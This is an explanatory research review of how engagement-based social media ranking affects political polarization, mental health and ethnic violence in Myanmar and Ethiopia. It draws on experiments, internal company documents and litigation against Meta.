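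*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments testing whether YouTube's recommendations change viewers' opinions. The experiments involved 8,883 Americans and used a website built to resemble YouTube. The videos and most of the links between them came from YouTube.

In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen, and for others, three did. Participants saw up to five videos, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

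The slanted recommendations raised the share of watched videos that agreed with the viewer by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Most measures of opinion did not change. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage studies, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The experiments could detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale, and they did detect larger ones when the researchers varied which video moderates saw first. The videos could evidently persuade people, so the recommendations may have had a small effect because they changed so little of what people watched in each session. Participants chose at most four videos, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video.

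Liu and colleagues tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The assignment did not substantially change people's attitudes. They also found that YouTube's real recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing, on a small number of susceptible people, or from earlier versions of YouTube's system. They point out that 23 minutes of exposure is long for research on persuasion. In comparable studies published in the same journal over a decade, half of the participants' exposures lasted less than about 100 seconds. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and others with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompts led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their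 attitudes.

### How the results can all be true

Guess and colleagues' Facebook study measured what happens when ranking stops for people who are used to it. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes in that situation, but they did find one when they switched ranking on, which the Facebook study did not test.

Platforms also differ in how much politics people see. Political posts made up about 14% of what Facebook users saw during the 2020 study and 5% of what Instagram users saw. They made up about half of both feeds on X, although the studies may have classified posts differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, concludes from the Facebook and X experiments that persuasion varies with the platform, the population and the moment.

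Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. Most people have supported the same party for years, but may have only a vague opinion of a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is why views on current events changed but partisanship did not.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed participants' feelings towards the other party within a week. Their experiment targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas switching feeds on X also replaced news with activism and added entertainment. The participants were all partisans with political feeds, and the researchers measured their feelings during the experiment or the day after.

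Studies conflict on whether more hostile feeds make users feel colder towards the other side. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking raised the share of political tweets that were hostile to the other side by about a fifth. Piccardi and colleagues raised exposure to hostile posts by a similar proportion and found colder feelings, yet Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization when they switched X's ranking on. The difference may arise because the studies defined hostility differently, or because people get used to a more hostile feed over seven weeks. But the effects of ranking don't always fade. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found that alternative rankings reduced polarization in a six-month trial.

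### Where X's conservative tilt comes from

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's whole ranked feed with a chronological one, so their experiment can't show which part of the system favoured conservative posts. The engagement target, X's users and the choices of its owner, Elon Musk, are all possible causes.

Engagement is a plausible reason why the ranked feed showed more conservative posts. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so conservative posts would gain from the ranking if they attracted more responses. Replies may also contribute. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research finding that X favours posts that conflict with users' values, especially for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown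 more of them. Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes, so a left-leaning user who often argued with conservatives could easily have been shown more conservative posts. Seeing those posts would not necessarily change users' opinions, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Musk bought the company in 2022, although his choices may have added to the tilt. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment in which the company kept a control group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*.

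The clearest sign of a change to X's ranking dates from after Gauthier and colleagues' fieldwork. The News Minute describes an analysis by Mark Andrejevic and a co-author of prominent political accounts in 2024. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and retweets by 238%, far more than for other accounts, and right-leaning accounts in general gained visibility over progressive ones. A change to the ranking could have caused this, but the endorsement and the attempt to assassinate Trump on the same day could also have increased interest in these accounts without any such change.

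The user base is the hardest of the three to separate out. X's model learns from everyone's responses, so if conservatives became more active, it would predict more engagement for the posts they like. Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London, told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who used Twitter before Musk bought it have since become more conservative relative to people who did not. His research doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, and Musk also cut content moderation in those years.

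X's ranking therefore causes the tilt toward conservative posts. Engagement is probably one of the reasons, but no experiment has measured how much it contributes. To measure this, X would have to rank the same posts for the same users with and without its engagement predictions, then compare the share of conservative posts near the top.

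## Effects on time use, mood and mental health

Most experiments on mood and mental health compare using a platform with leaving it. Far fewer change only the ranking.

### Paying people to leave

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election, as part of the collaboration with Meta that also tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were paid to stay off during the first week, the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

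Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved their score on an index of these answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving one step on a five-point scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average.

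Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it, and all of that time went to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with whatever replaced it, such as TikTok or YouTube, and the experiment could not detect any effect on mood that they share.

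The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all who did had agreed to leave the platform for the payment offered. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the platforms' users, but only on characteristics they had measured.

Seven earlier experiments, with 130 to 1,955 participants each, found a larger average effect, 0.11 SD. Their estimates range from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and both extremes come from trials with about 150 people. Chance can easily produce a large effect in a trial that small, and researchers may be more likely to publish a trial that finds one.

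### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook's staged early expansion offers some evidence on what happens when a whole community joins, which researchers can't learn by paying individuals to leave. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges before it admitted the general public in September 2006.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges where access had stayed the same. If, for example, the share of students with depression rose from 25% to 28% at the first group of colleges and from 25% to 26% at the second, the method would attribute the extra two-percentage-point rise to Facebook.

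"Social Media and Mental Health" estimates that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise of two percentage points in depression from a base of 25%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at the highest risk of mental illness. After Facebook arrived, these students were also more likely to be diagnosed with depression and to take antidepressants.

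The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at the different colleges. This is open to question because the colleges that got Facebook first were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. The result did not change significantly when the researchers left out any one group of colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook did harm mainly by leading students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greater for students who might have felt left out, such as those living off campus, and Facebook changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. The platform had no News Feed during the roll-out, although some of the later surveys came after the feed began in 2006. Engagement-based ranking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, and just letting students look at one another's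 profiles could apparently do harm.

### What changes when only the ranking changes

Ranking affects how long people stay. In the 2020 study by Guess and colleagues, participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Switching to the chronological feed thus cut their time by about a fifth. In the Chinese sleep-reminder experiment, a temporary change to the ranking raised late-night use for weeks, but the researchers did not measure mood or sleep.

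Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's feed ranking raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. Well-being fell by an estimated 0.033 SD, which was not statistically significant. Switching the ranking off also left well-being almost unchanged, with an estimated fall of 0.010 SD.

The estimate for switching X's ranking off is more precise than the one for switching it on. The figures for switching it on imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 SD better to 0.10 SD worse, so the harm could be as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook. The interval for switching it off runs from about 0.03 SD better to 0.05 SD worse, so a few weeks of chronological order probably brought little or no improvement on average for people already used to the ranked feed.

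Ranking can still affect how people feel while they read. Twitter's ranked tweets made readers angrier and slightly happier, and moving hostile posts down the feed on X reduced anger at the time but not in the survey afterwards. A difference in mood during ten minutes of scrolling may not show up in life satisfaction seven weeks later, because life satisfaction depends on much more than a feed.

### Autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling

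Ranking is only one of the features that keep people using an app. Autoplay starts the next video without being asked, endless scrolling keeps loading more posts, and notifications bring people back. A chronological feed can have all three, and a feed ranked by predicted engagement could stop after 30 posts.

Quynh Hoang, who studies digital consumption at the University of Leicester, and colleagues interviewed 32 people who considered themselves excessive users and analysed online discussions of heavy use. Participants described opening apps by reflex, in one case before being fully awake. Hoang attributes this partly to designs that remove natural stopping points and partly to unpredictable rewards such as personalised videos, which, unlike the missing stopping points, depend on ranking. The interviews are good evidence of what losing control feels like, but people can't reliably tell which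 feature made them stay.

Public disputes also often treat these features together. In February 2026, the European Commission cited endless scrolling and autoplay in a preliminary finding against TikTok's design. In a Los Angeles trial that month, Adam Mosseri distinguished "problematic use" of Instagram from clinical addiction. Meta argued that the plaintiff's difficulties came from childhood trauma, and has long said that it gives parents effective tools to limit use.

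Deactivation experiments remove every feature at once, so they can't show how much each one contributes. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to four groups, with feeds that are either ranked or chronological and either endless or finite. If people spent longer on endless feeds, whether ranked or chronological, but ranking made no difference to mood, regulators would have more reason to require stopping points than to require changes to ranking.

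### How an average near zero can hide harm

Suppose ranking lowers well-being by 0.5 SD for 5% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by 0.025 SD, which is too small for the X experiment to detect. If another 5% of users gain 0.5 SD, perhaps because they find people who share an unusual illness, the average effect is zero.

Researchers can study the vulnerable group separately only if they can identify its members and recruit enough of them. In the part of the X experiment that switched ranking on, a vulnerable group of 5% of participants would have been about 60 people split between two feeds, too few for a reliable test.

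The 2020 deactivation experiment was much larger, and the effect of leaving Instagram does seem to have varied by age and sex. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD after leaving, while the estimates for younger men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and a test for differences between the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People over 35 benefited more from leaving Facebook than younger users did. People who felt worse at the start did not benefit significantly more from leaving either platform, although an earlier Facebook experiment had found that they did.

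Other studies of distressed young adults report improvement, but their methods are weaker. Psychiatric Times' *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (2026) describes a study in which 295 people aged 18 to 24 completed a week of reduced social media use. Symptoms of depression fell by 25%, with the largest drop in those who started with severe symptoms. But the study had no control group, and people who feel unusually bad one week tend to feel better the next whatever they do.

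HealthDay's *Cutting Back On Social Media Could Ease Depression, Anxiety In Young Adults* (2026) reports that distressed people who became infrequent users improved. These people chose to cut back, and may have been able to because they already felt better. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety, in which a daily limit reduced loneliness about equally for men and women.

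### The dispute over teenagers

The large deactivation experiments excluded anyone under 18, so the argument about teenagers relies on other evidence. One side believes that social media has substantially worsened young people's mental health. Members of the Tech and Society Lab make this case in *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe*, an essay in After Babel, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter.

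The experimental evidence comes mainly from trials in which people reduce or stop their use. A 2026 meta-analysis by Lopes and others of 35 such trials, with 7,160 college-age participants, found that symptoms of depression fell by 0.21 SD and anxiety by 0.27 SD. School prevention programmes, which many people consider worth running, reduce depression and anxiety by about 0.21 and 0.18 SD. A small effect can also matter when nearly every teenager is exposed. Lopes and others estimate that halving the number of heavy users could prevent 8.7% of cases of depressive symptoms, assuming that heavy use is a cause of the symptoms.

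The essay also argues that trials on individuals miss part of the harm. A teenager who quits alone may feel excluded, but if the whole class quits, they may start meeting after school. Braghieri and colleagues' college study partly supports this argument because it measured effects on whole communities. The essay counts sexual extortion, cyberbullying and compulsive use as harms in themselves, even if they don't change depression scores.

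Sceptics reply that the connection between time on social media and mental health almost disappears once researchers account for personality, family and school. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, the psychologist Ferguson (2026) cites three meta-analyses that found weak or no effects from cutting back. He also objects that the methods of one influential trial were not registered in advance, so the researchers' expectations may have produced a false positive.

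Unhappiness may also lead to heavy use. Brown (2026), in *'Class Divide' in Teen Social Media Habits Could Explain Differences*, discusses a survey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Among girls who spent at least four hours a day on social media, 19% thought they were happier than their peers, compared with 39% of girls who spent less than an hour. Moderate and light users differed little, and the pattern did not appear among boys. Brown notes that girls who are already anxious or lonely may turn to their phones more, and that heavy and light users also differ in social class.

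Participants in the trials know whether they have given up social media, and many have heard that doing so should make them feel better. These expectations could help explain why the trials in the meta-analysis found effects several times as large as those in the 2020 experiment, where the comparison group also deactivated briefly, partly to reduce such expectations. But the gap could also arise because most people in the 2020 experiment were older than the students in these trials, and because its participants moved much of their time to other apps.

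A recent failure to replicate the trial that Ferguson criticises is less damaging than some headlines suggested. In 2018, Melissa Hunt and others asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes a day each. The students became less lonely, and those who began with severe symptoms of depression improved, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. Researchers at Carleton University later tried various limits on 644 iPhone users under 30 and found no meaningful benefit.

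ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* reports that hardly anyone kept to the limits. Of 346 people with a time limit who provided follow-up data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day for even one week. In another trial, with 229 people and a one-hour limit, more than half never met the target on any of the 21 days. The trials therefore show that telling young adults to cut back does little, but they can't show what would happen if young adults actually cut back. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment, people who chose their own limits reduced their use.

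### What happens when researchers follow the same teenagers

Studies that follow people over time can test whether heavier use comes before worse mental health. A large 2026 meta-analysis by Teague and others, cited by After Babel, linked social media use to later depression, substance use and lower grades, among other problems.

Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. According to tportal's *Rušenje mita* ("Debunking a myth"), pupils who increased their social media use from one year to the next did not go on to have more symptoms of anxiety or depression. This held for girls and boys, and for both chatting and passive scrolling. The researchers suggest that mood may affect online habits more than those habits affect mood, but they warn that abusive messages and extreme content can still do serious harm.

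A study sent 479 Dutch teenagers a questionnaire every day for 100 days. For almost 60% of them, heavier social media use was associated with declines in at least two of well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and no improvement in the third (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*). Another 13.6% had both better and worse outcomes. Use of TikTok, YouTube and, slightly less so, Instagram tended to be associated with worse outcomes, while use of WhatsApp and Snapchat was associated with neutral or better ones.

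This difference between platforms is consistent with harm from ranked feeds, since people use WhatsApp mainly to send messages. But talking to friends may be good for teenagers whatever the other apps do, and someone may open TikTok because they have had a bad day. The Dutch and Manchester results are also compatible, since heavier use could coincide with a worse day without leading to more depression a year later.

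Results for adults are similarly weak over longer periods. Al Jadeed's *تستخدم مواقع التواصل لساعات؟* ("Do you use social media for hours?") reports on a year-long study of 1,966 Americans. Heavy users of YouTube and TikTok were less satisfied with life on average, but changes in a person's own use hardly predicted later changes in satisfaction.

Expert bodies have judged the evidence by different standards. The US Surgeon General looked for proof of safety and warned in 2023 that nobody had shown social media to be sufficiently safe for children and adolescents. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine looked for proof of harm and concluded later that year that research did not establish that social media changes adolescent health across the population. These conclusions can both be true. The American Psychological Association judged that social media is not inherently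 good or bad for young people, and that its effects depend on the child and on what they see.

### When a feed fills with distressing posts

A ranking system can keep showing a user content that matches a low mood. If a teenager lingers on a video about self-harm, the software may rank similar videos higher. Teenagers who skip such videos would see fewer of them, so the average feed could look harmless even if some teenagers see many.

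Journalists and campaigners have tested feeds with accounts that behave in a fixed way. In a 2021 investigation, The Wall Street Journal programmed a TikTok account to linger on sad videos. After 224 videos and 36 minutes of viewing, roughly 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than an automated account.

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 and used them to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. One account received a video about suicide within three minutes. TikTok objected that real people don't use the app this way, and that the group had counted videos about recovery together with harmful ones. Such tests show that a feed can respond quickly to a narrow interest, but they can't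 show how many teenagers get a feed like this or how it affects them, because no real teenagers use the test accounts.

The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017, examined what she had seen online. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In 2022, the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death more than minimally, and that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking. A Meta executive who was shown posts at the inquest said most of them were safe, but apologised for some that had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's representative accepted that its site had not been safe at the time. The finding concerns one death, and an inquest cannot establish how Molly would have fared with a different feed.

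The companies' own research covers more people. According to slides from 2019 that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure described girls who already had body image concerns, and that on most other problems, including loneliness, more of the affected teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These findings rest on users' own judgements of Instagram's effects, which may be wrong.

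Meta also ran a deactivation study in 2020. According to the court filings that made it public in 2025, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that participants' existing beliefs about Facebook had influenced the result. The influence of such beliefs is a reasonable concern about any study in which people know they have quit, including the published ones.

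In another internal study, which Reuters reported in October 2025, Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then examined samples of their Instagram feeds. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of posts focused on bodies, judged body types or related to disordered eating, compared with 3.3% among the others. Meta said the work showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that it had since halved the age-inappropriate content shown to teenagers.

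The researchers could not tell whether the posts had made these teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had sought them out. Even in the second case, a feed that responds to attention would probably show them more such posts. Asking users which posts they want to see might reduce this, but only for those who recognise that the posts are bad for them.

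## Feeds and ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The gravest accusation against engagement-based ranking is that it helped spread incitement to ethnic killing. Critics say this happened on Facebook in Myanmar, where the army attacked the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, and in Ethiopia, where war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020.

Three separate problems may have contributed to the violence in each country. People published posts that incited violence. Facebook left many of them up, partly because it had few moderators who understood the local languages and little software that could process them. Its ranking and recommendations may also have shown the posts to people who would not otherwise have seen them. Evidence of hateful posts or poor moderation doesn't establish that ranking spread the posts further.

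Failures in ranking and moderation can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose 10,000 followers of a page see a hateful post, and each view leads to an average of r more views through sharing. The post then gets 10,000/(1 − r) views in total. If ranking raises r from 0.5 to 0.75, the total doubles from 20,000 to 40,000. But if moderators remove the post before any shared copy reaches a reader, it gets 10,000 views with either ranking. The extra 20,000 views require both the change in ranking and the failure to remove the post, so they can't be divided neatly between the two.

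### Myanmar up to 2017

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority who had faced persecution in Myanmar for decades before Facebook arrived. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, in a case about the state's responsibility and not Facebook's, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide*, 2026). The court estimated that about 10,000 Rohingya died (WGCU, *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya*, 2026). It rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide (The Thaiger).

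People almost certainly used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 to establish the army's role. An organised campaign of this kind can reach an audience without engagement-based ranking, because people who follow a page can also see its posts in a chronological feed.

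The evidence of poor moderation is also strong. Amnesty International reported that in mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. Rohingya refugees who later sued the company alleged that users could post in Burmese but had to report posts through an English interface.

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of a UN fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence in Myanmar, TIME reported. The mission's report that August was more cautious. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, "Facebook is the Internet", and described the company's response as slow and ineffective, according to Euronews (2018). But it also said that the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed examination, in a passage quoted by Silicon Republic. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*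 (Irving, 2018) notes that the mission regretted that Facebook would not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Without such data, the mission could not measure how much ranking had contributed.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR and published it in November 2018. The company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The recommendations it publicised included enforcing its rules more strictly, working more closely with local groups and releasing data on Myanmar. These mainly address moderation and transparency. The assessment did not measure how ranking affected the reach of hateful posts.

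Amnesty made the case against ranking most fully in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Adevărul's *Cum răspândesc algoritmii Facebook mesajele de ură* ("How Facebook's algorithms spread messages of hate") reports that Amnesty concluded Meta had contributed substantially to the abuses and knew, or should have known, that its algorithms were amplifying dangerous content.

One of Amnesty's examples is from 2014, before the killings, when Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by creating stickers that users could post in reply to hateful content. Activists noticed that posts with these stickers seemed to become more visible, apparently because the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest. If so, condemning a post with a sticker helped it spread, as the angry reaction could. This evidence comes from activists' observations rather than a controlled comparison.

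According to Amnesty, an internal Facebook document from 2020 showed that more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Rohingya preaching, came from Facebook suggesting it after other videos. However, the figure covers only one video and dates from three years after the army's main campaign.

In an internal document from 2019, Facebook's staff also wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish on the company's products. This admission is significant because the staff had access to the data, but it is a general conclusion and does not show how much incitement these features spread in Myanmar.

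Facebook adopted its "meaningful social interactions" target in 2018, so any effect its feed had on the 2017 violence in Myanmar must have come from earlier versions of the ranking.

### Ethiopia from 2020

In the Tigray war, Ethiopia's federal government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). A peace agreement ended the war in November 2022, but the truce has since collapsed, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

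The best-documented case is the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, Facebook posts linked him to the TPLF, and users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and they urged readers to act quickly. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* that his university department and home address also appeared online. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

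Facebook was poorly prepared to moderate posts like these. In 2021 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that in 2020 the company had lacked software to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. This gap could affect ranking as well as removal, since a system can't automatically demote hateful posts it can't detect. Gathimba also describes complaints from Ethiopian members of Facebook's trusted partner programme, which lets local organisations report harmful content. One member said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

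There is less evidence on ranking. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inciting posts because it wanted to protect its figures for meaningful social interactions. If so, the engagement target influenced moderation too, and the two failures were connected. But a general preference inside the company doesn't show what happened to the posts about Meareg.

Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed the company's documents, told the US Senate in 2021 that engagement-based ranking was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia. She knew the company's research well, but this was her judgement rather than the result of a test in Ethiopia. Amnesty's 2023 report, *A Death Sentence for My Father*, reached a similar conclusion. Amnesty is not a disinterested observer, because one of its legal advisers, Fisseha Tekle, is suing Meta over posts about himself.

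Facebook's records could show whether each viewer saw the posts about Meareg because they followed the account, a friend shared the posts or Facebook recommended them. Researchers would then have to estimate how many of those viewers would have seen the posts in a feed that did not use engagement predictions. They could not infer this from a high view count alone, because alarming news about a local person can spread quickly in any feed.

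### Why experiments can't settle it

Researchers could not ethically expose randomly chosen towns to incitement during a war to test whether it caused more deaths. An experiment on individual users would also miss much of the effect. A man who never opens Facebook may join a crowd because his neighbour joined it, and the victim may not have seen the post either.

Violence is also rare, which makes a feed's effect on it hard to detect in an experiment. Suppose one user in 100,000 joins an attack in a given year and a certain ranking doubles that risk. A year-long experiment with 100,000 users in each group would have, on average, one attacker in the group without that ranking and two in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments on X in the United States avoided this problem by measuring feelings towards the other party, but a change in those feelings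 is very different from a change in violence.

Researchers have therefore looked for events that changed people's access to a platform for reasons unrelated to local hatred. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz did this in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of attacks on refugees in Germany. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, attacks rose more in municipalities where more people used the page.

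Such places might react more strongly to news about refugees even without Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore examined internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off from the posts without changing local attitudes. The link between posts and attacks largely disappeared during major outages. This is good evidence that social media helped turn hostility into violence, although an internet outage also cuts off messaging and other websites.

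Irving cites the German study to support the claim that Facebook's algorithms promote hateful content. But the study measured exposure to Facebook, not the effect of its ranking.

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023) used Twitter's early success at a 2007 festival in Texas to identify places where more people had adopted the platform for largely accidental reasons. After Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with more Twitter users. Twitter's feed was still chronological when the campaign began, so a platform may be able to contribute to such crimes without engagement-based ranking.

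*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), a study of the Russian network VK, also measured the effect of access. To estimate it, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues used the home cities of students who had attended university with VK's founder, because the network spread early among those students' contacts. Wider use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find one another and coordinate. Ranking might help like-minded people meet, but search and group pages would also do so.

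### Meta's response and the lawsuits

Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been "too slow to act" in Myanmar, and said it now had better technology for identifying hate speech. On the day the UN mission published its report, Facebook removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages, including the account of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. The admission and the changes concern moderation, and Meta has not accepted that its ranking caused the violence.

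Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok found 612 posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. The group assessed 232 posts on Facebook and warned that weaker moderation could bring back the climate that preceded the atrocities.

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion. They claimed that Facebook's design boosted hateful posts and taught users to write more of them by rewarding such posts with likes and comments. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The judges relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that bars US courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users post. The court had already ruled that recommending users' posts is part of publishing them,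 even if nobody asked for the recommendation.

The court did not decide whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence, because at that stage of a case judges assume that plausible allegations are true and ask only whether the law allows the claim. The refugees' complaint about English-only reporting tools might have had a better chance, since the same court had allowed a claim about reporting tools against Twitter in 2025. But their lawyers barely argued it on appeal and so lost the right to rely on it.

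All three judges wrote that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would treat a recommendation as the platform's own message, which the law would not protect. The legal scholar Goldman, however, thinks the facts look like a straightforward case for immunity (*Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, 2026). The refugees asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request in June 2026 (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026).

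The Ethiopian case is in Kenya, where Section 230 isn't part of the law. Tekle, Meareg's son Abrham and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, filed it in December 2022. Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service required such disputes to go to American courts. On 3 April 2025 the High Court allowed the case to proceed, because contractors in Nairobi were moderating Facebook posts when the petitioners filed it.

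The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday*, published shortly before the hearing, notes that the court had not yet decided any of the allegations. Meta has publicly defended itself by saying it invests heavily in moderation. A trial could go further than the American case by examining how the ranking treated the posts about Meareg.

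### How strong the case against ranking is

Facebook's ranking probably gave some incitement in both countries a larger audience. The company's staff concluded this about hate speech in general, and the stickers and the Wirathu video suggest how it could have happened in Myanmar. Nobody has published an estimate of the increase.

The evidence that this larger audience led to more killing is much weaker. In Myanmar, soldiers carried out a systematic campaign, and their commanders did not need a feed to give orders, though posts may have increased public support or encouraged civilians to take part. The feed is more likely to have contributed to Meareg's killing, because posts named him and said where to find him. But the killers may have learned about him from an acquaintance, or from a post that any feed would have shown them.

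Many countries with similar ranking had no mass killing, so ranking alone can't cause it. It could still have contributed where persecution, organised propaganda and weak moderation were already present, much as VK increased hate crimes only in cities that were already strongly nationalist.

When Facebook removed the Myanmar accounts and pages in 2018, it said it had preserved their data and content. If it also kept records of how each post reached its viewers, independent researchers could use them to estimate how much of the audience came from ranking. Linking that audience to particular attacks would be harder, because researchers would also need local records of who took part and what they had seen.

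## Whether influence without intent is manipulation, and who answers for it

Amnesty complained that Meta knew, or should have known, what its ranking was doing in Myanmar, but did not allege that the company wanted the violence. Many complaints about engagement-based ranking are similar. Philosophers disagree about whether unplanned influence can be manipulation. Courts and regulators mostly ask other questions, such as whether the company took reasonable care.

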